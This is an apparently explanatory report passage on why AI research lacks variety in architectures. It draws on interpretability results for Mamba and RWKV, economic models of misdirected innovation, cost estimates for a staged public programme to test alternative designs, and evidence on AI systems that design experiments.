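| Design | Understand | Predict | Limit | Correct | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Better, if its statements match its calculations | Possibly better | Better, as a check on other systems | Unclear | Untested at scale |
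| Guaranteed safe AI | Little change | Better, if the world model holds | Much better, if the world model holds | Needs a new proof | Proven for narrow systems |
| LeCun's planner | Objectives readable, predictions often not | Unclear | Better, if predictions are right | Easier for objectives | Short robot tasks |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Better | Slightly better | No change | Possibly easier | 100 to 1,000 times the computing |
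| Concept-based language model | Better for named concepts | Slightly better | Slightly better | Easier for named concepts | Good at classifying, less tested at writing |
| Learning only from rewards | Worse | Worse | No change | Harder | Superhuman in some games |
| Reasoning in hidden vectors | Worse | Worse | Slightly worse | Harder | Possibly more efficient |

### Whether safety tools carry over

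Safety researchers have also done much of their work on transformers, so a new architecture could set them back even if it was no harder to understand. In 2024 Google DeepMind released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal numbers as a combination of a few features, many of which people can name. Making the collection took about 15% as much computing as training the Gemma model with nine billion weights. Researchers would have to repeat most of that work for any new model, including another transformer, so the main loss from a new architecture would be their experience and software. Tests that only examine a system's answers would still work on any system that writes text.

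Early evidence on tools for looking inside a network is encouraging. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues tried three of them on Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a modern recurrent network. One changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal numbers. Another extracts the model's provisional prediction of the next word after each layer. The third looks for the correct answer inside models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Most of the tools worked with little change, and the researchers could also steer the models through their running memory, which a transformer doesn't have.

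Later that year, Junxuan Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba with a transformer and found that most of the features were similar. The circuits for continuing a repeated sequence were also similar, except that Mamba stored information about a token one position later than expected. A researcher who looked only where a transformer would store that information could miss it.

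Mamba and RWKV were easy cases because both learn to predict text and process it one token at a time. A system that learns only from rewards is a harder case. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, for ideas that human players didn't use. They picked positions that illustrated each idea and gave them to four grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four did better on new positions of the same kind, though some of the ideas still had no name.

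## Why research variety is underfunded, and what it would cost

Most of the designs that might be easier to oversee have never been tested at large scale. A company that paid for a test would bear the whole cost if the design failed, and would have to share the benefit with rivals if it worked. Most economic models of this problem predict too little variety, though a few predict too much. The tests would cost little compared with what investors already spend on AI.

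Klinger and colleagues give three reasons to value variety. If the main method turns out to have a serious flaw, a field with alternatives can switch. Schools and hospitals may have little data or need explanations, so a different kind of system may suit them better. And new methods often combine old ones, as when AlphaGo joined deep reinforcement learning to an older technique for searching through moves. The people who kept working on the alternatives receive hardly any of this value.

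### Inventing for a market that doesn't exist yet

In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), the economist Daron Acemoglu gives a two-period example in which a scientist divides their time between a technology that already sells and an alternative that may replace it in the second period. By then, someone else may have improved on the scientist's invention, and under the model's patent system the improver takes the market without paying royalties.

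Suppose the alternative has a 50% chance of taking over, and someone else has an 80% chance of improving any invention before the second period. An improvement raises the invention's value by half. If a successful invention is worth 1 in each period that people use it, it has the following expected value.

| | Current technology | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| To the inventor | 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
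| To society | 1 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 1.5) = 1.7 | 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 1.5) = 0.7 |

Society still benefits when someone else improves the invention, but the inventor gets nothing. If the chance of success rises with the square root of the time spent, a profit-seeking scientist gives the alternative less than 1% of their time, while a planner acting for society would give it about 14%.

The gap shrinks if inventors can expect to keep their lead. If the chance that someone else improves on the invention is 20% instead of 80%, the scientist gives the alternative 7.5% and the planner gives it 11%. Leads in AI tend to be short. Google invented the transformer and holds a patent on it, but OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on the same architecture.

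The result also depends on how likely the alternative is to take over. If the chance is 5% instead of 50%, even the planner gives it only about 0.1% of the available time. In Acemoglu's full model, too, the market's neglect of alternatives is harmful only if they replace current technologies often enough. Someone who thinks language models will never need replacing could therefore accept his argument and still fund only language models.

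Kortum (2012) illustrates the argument in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* by asking, "Why don't we have better electric cars by now?" He explains that without a mass market, an improvement would bring little immediate profit. Electric cars have improved a great deal since, partly because phones and laptops had already created a market for better batteries. A neglected AI method might similarly find a smaller market of its own. In a later lecture, *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu drew on studies from several fields and found suggestive evidence that markets distort the direction of research.

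Acemoglu sees a partial remedy in researchers who don't maximise profit. Some are unusually good at the neglected technology, some are more optimistic about it, and some just like working on it. He thinks this may justify universities and other non-profit laboratories, where these researchers can follow their own judgement. That remedy has probably weakened, since most new AI PhDs now go to companies.

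### Too many people in the same race

Research effort can be badly divided between problems even if inventors receive the full value of their work. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) show this in *On the Direction of Innovation* with an example of two researchers, two periods and two problems, one worth 3 and the other 1. A researcher working alone has a 3 in 8 chance of solving a problem in one period. Two working on the same problem have only a 1 in 2 chance between them, because they partly duplicate each other's work.

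The expected total value is about 2.55 if the two researchers start on different problems and 2.50 if both start on the more valuable one. But if one has chosen the more valuable problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from working on the other problem, so both choose the same one. Neither considers that joining lowers the other's chance of winning. They also ignore that a good problem left unsolved today can still be solved later.

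The loss in this example is only 2%. With many problems and researchers who can't move between them, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best division of effort could be worth up to about 20% more than the market's division. They expect the loss to be much larger when researchers do move. The model has a fixed number of researchers, so a boom in one area must draw people from another. Patents don't help, because they reward solutions and nobody owns an unsolved problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising less profitable lines of research, perhaps with a levy on patent profits.

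*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) examines rivals with the same goal, rather than researchers working on separate problems such as translating speech and predicting protein shapes. Suppose two laboratories each have a 40% chance of building a much better language model, and split the prize if both succeed. If their projects are similar, both succeed 28% of the time, so there is a 52% chance that at least one succeeds. If the projects are independent, both succeed only 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 64%.

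A laboratory that switches to an independent project therefore raises society's expected benefit by 12 percentage points. Its expected share of the prize rises by only 6, and the other 6 go to its rival, which now wins alone more often. If the independent project costs an extra 8% of the prize, the laboratory won't switch, although society would gain. Dasgupta and Maskin tentatively conclude that academics, too, "work on projects which are far too similar!" But they also find that a winner-takes-all race can make firms spend too much and take too many risks, so more spending doesn't always help.

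In Bryan and Lemus (2017), *The direction of innovation*, firms race to finish easy projects before their rivals, but also take on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value. Researchers in the model can switch projects freely and never duplicate one another's work, so it is best for everyone to work on the most valuable line and then move to the next, and the waste comes from choosing the wrong line.

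To correct both distortions, a government would have to consider inventions that nobody made. A prize committee can measure a 2% gain from a modified transformer, but not the architecture the same team would otherwise have built. Bryan and Lemus conclude, in a version of their abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution (2017), that patents and prizes may even do worse than no policy.

Some economists reach different conclusions about competition. Igor Letina, in *The road not taken*, finds that stronger competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication, while mergers reduce both variety and duplication. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* shows that firms may explore too many paths if exploring one lets them block their rivals from it. Blocking seems hard in AI, where researchers have freely copied one another's architectures, so too little variety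 is the more likely problem. However, none of these models has been fitted to AI data, and none can be used to calculate the right amount of variety.

### How a scientific community might divide its effort

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how scientists should divide themselves between rival methods. If each backs the most promising one, nobody tries the others, and the community fails if that method fails.

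Consider ten teams and two methods, only one of which can work. Method A has a 70% chance of being the right one, B has 30%, and each team using the right method has a 40% chance of success. With $n$ teams on A, the chance that at least one team succeeds is

$$0.7\,(1-0.6^{\,n})+0.3\,(1-0.6^{\,10-n}).$$

That gives 70% if all ten teams choose A and 93% if six choose A and four choose B, because the last four teams would add almost nothing on A but a lot on B.

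Kitcher argued that ambition can improve how teams are divided between approaches. If credit goes to one successful team at random, a team in this example has a 7% chance of winning it when all ten are on A, and a 12% chance if it moves to B alone. Teams keep moving until eight are on A and two are on B, which gives the community an 88% chance of success. Competing for credit therefore achieves most of the benefit, though B still has too few teams. In AI, a team on B would also need roughly the same pay and access to computers as a team on A.

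Another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, simulated scientists who learn from one another's results. Each scientist keeps testing whichever of two methods looks better so far. When everyone sees every result, an early run of bad luck can make the whole community drop the better method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups that share fewer results take longer to agree but choose the better method more often.

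Zollman's example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in samples from more than a thousand patients, and most doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. In 2017, though, Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues found that sharing less helps only when the problem is hard, with few scientists or little data. Hiding results would be a poor policy for AI in any case, since teams would repeat one another's failures. A better policy would be to share results and pay some teams to continue after disappointing ones.

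### Trying several designs at once

Parallel research can save money even if only one design succeeds. Richard Nelson worked this out for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells his 1961 example of a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design needs $100 million and 50 months. Scherer added the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one.

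| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three in turn | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Building two prototypes is cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a bad design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is best. If delay costs less than about $500,000 a month, building prototypes one after another is cheaper than building two at once. Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects in an earlier memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, for cases where the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished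 system.

Training a small AI model easily meets the last condition. But it is a less reliable way to identify a good design than building the aircraft prototype, because the ranking of AI architectures can change with size.

A rejected method can also be useful later. Scherer describes how the United States began the atomic bomb project with five ways of producing the material, each expected to cost about $100 million. It cancelled the centrifuge plant in November 1942 because the method had proved intractable, but centrifuges later became the preferred method of poorer countries.

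Approaches to AI may each have a much lower chance of success than those aircraft designs. If 20 approaches each have a 5% chance, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

Trying more approaches helps less when they are likely to fail together. If the 20 approaches are five ideas with four versions each, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success falls to 23%. Or suppose there is a 50% chance that some shared flaw, such as a dependence on deep learning, ruins all 20, and otherwise each has a 10% chance of success. Each approach still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is only 44%. Choosing approaches that would fail for different reasons may matter as much as choosing more of them.

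But one approach's failure can also make the others more likely to succeed, because, as Dasgupta and Maskin point out, a basic research problem sometimes has only one right method. In the extreme case, 20 approaches with a 5% chance each would be certain to include the right one. All these figures depend on the 5%, which is a guess. At 1% each, 20 independent approaches have an 18% chance of at least one success, and it would take about 100 to reach 64%.

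Scherer also worked out how to schedule projects that each have a 5% chance of success when the funder wants to be 95% sure of at least one success. The cheapest plan starts 6 projects in the first period and, as long as none has succeeded, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the next five. Most of the saving comes from adding a second period, so a funder doesn't need a complicated schedule.

### What one test costs

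Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of text. Two of them produce the prediction, and the other four calculate how to change the weight. The cost of renting chips is therefore roughly

$$\frac{6\times\text{weights}\times\text{tokens}}{\text{useful operations per second}\times3600}\times\text{price per chip-hour}.$$

The table assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour and a speed of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second per chip, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022.

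| Training run | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | 83 | $170 |
| 8 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 33,000 | $67,000 |
| 8 billion weights, 3.5 trillion tokens | 117,000 | $233,000 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 69 million | $139 million |

The third run is as large as the biggest in Nvidia's comparison of transformers, Mamba and hybrids, so a useful test of an architecture can cost less than one researcher's annual pay. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer operations to train than the fourth run.

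Rental prices vary with the chip, the length of the contract and demand, and the cost of a run changes in proportion to the rental price. At $3 an hour per chip, the largest run would cost $208 million. With a newer chip that performed 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second and rented for $4 an hour, it would cost $123 million.

An unfamiliar architecture could cost much more to test. If it runs so inefficiently on current hardware that each chip performs only 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, the largest run would cost $556 million. The factor of six is also only a rule of thumb for ordinary dense networks, so a symbolic system or an agent that learns in a simulator would need a separate estimate.

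### A staged programme

A funder could test many approaches cheaply and spend large sums only on those that do well. The programme below illustrates this and is not meant as a forecast.

| Approaches | Cost of each | Total | What each budget might buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2 million | $100 million | Three researchers for a year and about seven runs at $67,000 |
| 15 | $10 million | $150 million | A larger team, fast chip routines and bigger models |
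| 5 | $50 million | $250 million | Two runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, plus staff and data |
| 1 | $400 million | $400 million | One run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and all the work around it |

The total is $900 million, which is less than AMI Labs raised in one round and about 0.18% of world venture funding in the first half of 2026. The last budget is nearly three times the price of its main training run because it also covers other expenses, including experiments. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that most of the computing OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

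Changing the assumptions makes the programme dearer, but still small beside private investment.

| Change | Total | Share of venture funding, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.9 billion | 0.18% |
| The final effort costs $1 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.29% |
| Everything costs twice as much | $1.8 billion | 0.35% |
| All five finalists get $400 million | $2.5 billion | 0.49% |
| All 50 get $400 million and nothing else | $20 billion | 3.9% |

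Staging saves a lot of money, but it can eliminate a good approach. If each of the 50 approaches has an independent 5% chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 92%. If each of the three selections then has a 70% chance of keeping a good approach, the chance that at least one good approach reaches the final test falls to roughly 58%. The funder could reduce that loss by training every candidate at several sizes and comparing how fast their errors fall as size increases, instead of ranking them on a single score. A method that helps only very large models might still be eliminated.

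Most existing public programmes are smaller. Britain's £59 million for Safeguarded AI would not cover the first stage, while LawZero's grant of up to C$300 million would pay for most of the first two. The whole programme, spread over five years, would cost $180 million a year, or 3% of what the US government spent on AI research in 2022.

In 2018 DARPA announced a larger programme, AI Next, with more than $2 billion for new and existing projects on machines that could reason in context and explain themselves. The main advances of the next few years came from language models instead. AI Next funded many things besides new approaches, so it did not directly test this plan, but it shows that a budget of this size does not guarantee major advances.

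### What the budget leaves out

Good researchers may be harder to find than money. The first stage needs only about 150 people, but few of them will have trained a large model, and companies will compete for those who have. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that standard estimates may overstate the effect of government research spending by as much as 30% to 50%, because some of the money raises scientists' pay. Researchers who join the programme also give up other useful work. For example, someone who could have cut 1% from the cost of a $139 million training run would have saved about $1.4 million.

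The transformer has had nine years of tuning. Some of that work is cheap to repeat, since a thousand runs of the smallest model in the cost table would cost about $170,000. Developing fast chip routines and gaining experience with very large runs take longer. A one-year test would probably underrate most new architectures, so the funder should judge how quickly they improve as well as how good they are.

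Public funders may also choose badly or refuse to end failing projects. Japan spent ten years on its Fifth Generation project without the commercial breakthrough it wanted. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Linda Cohen and Roger Noll studied six large American technology programmes and found that political support often kept projects going after their prospects had faded. Fixed budgets and published tests would make such projects easier to end, but the tests would bring back some of the faults of benchmarking, because teams would work towards them.

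A new approach could be dangerous if it succeeded. A system that learned only from rewards might become very capable before anyone could inspect it, and publishing the method would let less careful developers copy it. A funder could make further funding conditional on oversight. For instance, before an approach got $50 million, an independent team might have to show that it could detect deliberately planted faults in a smaller version. This rule would slow some promising approaches, but fast progress alone is a poor reason to fund an approach if the aim is to find systems that people can control.

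Klinger and colleagues warn that any attempt to preserve variety faces problems of information, incentives and scale. The programme's low cost solves only part of the scale problem. Governments also have an incentive to wait for one another, because a country that published its tests would pay for results everyone could use.

### Whether AI can run the experiments

AI can already reduce the cost of choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, and the same separate coding agent ran the experiments in every case. The model used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

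A gain of 2.3 times would save the staged programme's 50 first-stage teams about $14 million in total, out of a $900 million budget, because each team has only about $500,000 for computing. Better selection could be worth far more. If AI raised the chance of keeping a good approach from 70% to 85% at each of the three selections, the chance that one reached the final test would rise from roughly 58% to 79%. AI could also ease the shortage of researchers. But *TasteVal* measured skill at choosing good experiments on a set task, which is different from deciding which unfashionable approach deserves a test.

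For about a decade, researchers have used computers to search for architectures. In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used reinforcement learning and 800 graphics chips to train 12,800 candidate networks for recognising small images. Two years later, David So and colleagues searched for a better transformer by starting with the transformer and changing its parts. Searches like these can find improvements, but people decide in advance which parts the computer can combine, which limits how unusual the result can be.

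Language models have made such searches cheaper and more flexible. In 2025 Yixiu Liu and colleagues described ASI-Arch, a system that proposed architectures, wrote the code and analysed the results. It ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 chip-hours, and they reported that 106 of its designs beat its starting points. At $2 per chip-hour, the experiments would cost $40,000, or about $23 each. But all the designs were forms of linear attention, and the best ones relied more on familiar components than the rest did. This may be because familiar components work, or because small early tests favour them.

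Esteban Real and colleagues at Google tried a much broader search in 2020. Their program, AutoML-Zero, started with basic mathematical operations and evolved whole learning algorithms. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, though only on simple image tasks. Broader searches waste more time on bad candidates, so they should become more practical as experiments get cheaper.

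If every team asks the same AI for advice, variety may still fall. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated scientists making a series of yes-or-no choices, where the value of one choice could depend on others. The scientists could experiment within their own specialism, copy a successful neighbour or ask an AI about some of the choices. When the AI gave everyone the same advice, it helped only if the choices it advised on were largely independent of the rest and the scientists used it in moderation. Otherwise they settled on similar strategies too soon and did worse in the long run.

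Picking at random from several good recommendations didn't reliably solve this, but fitting the advice to each scientist's other choices helped across many kinds of problems. The simulation was not about AI architectures, but the choices in designing one depend heavily on each other. The best training settings for a transformer may be wrong for a spiking network, and an AI that recommended those settings to all 50 teams could make most of the alternatives look worse than they are.
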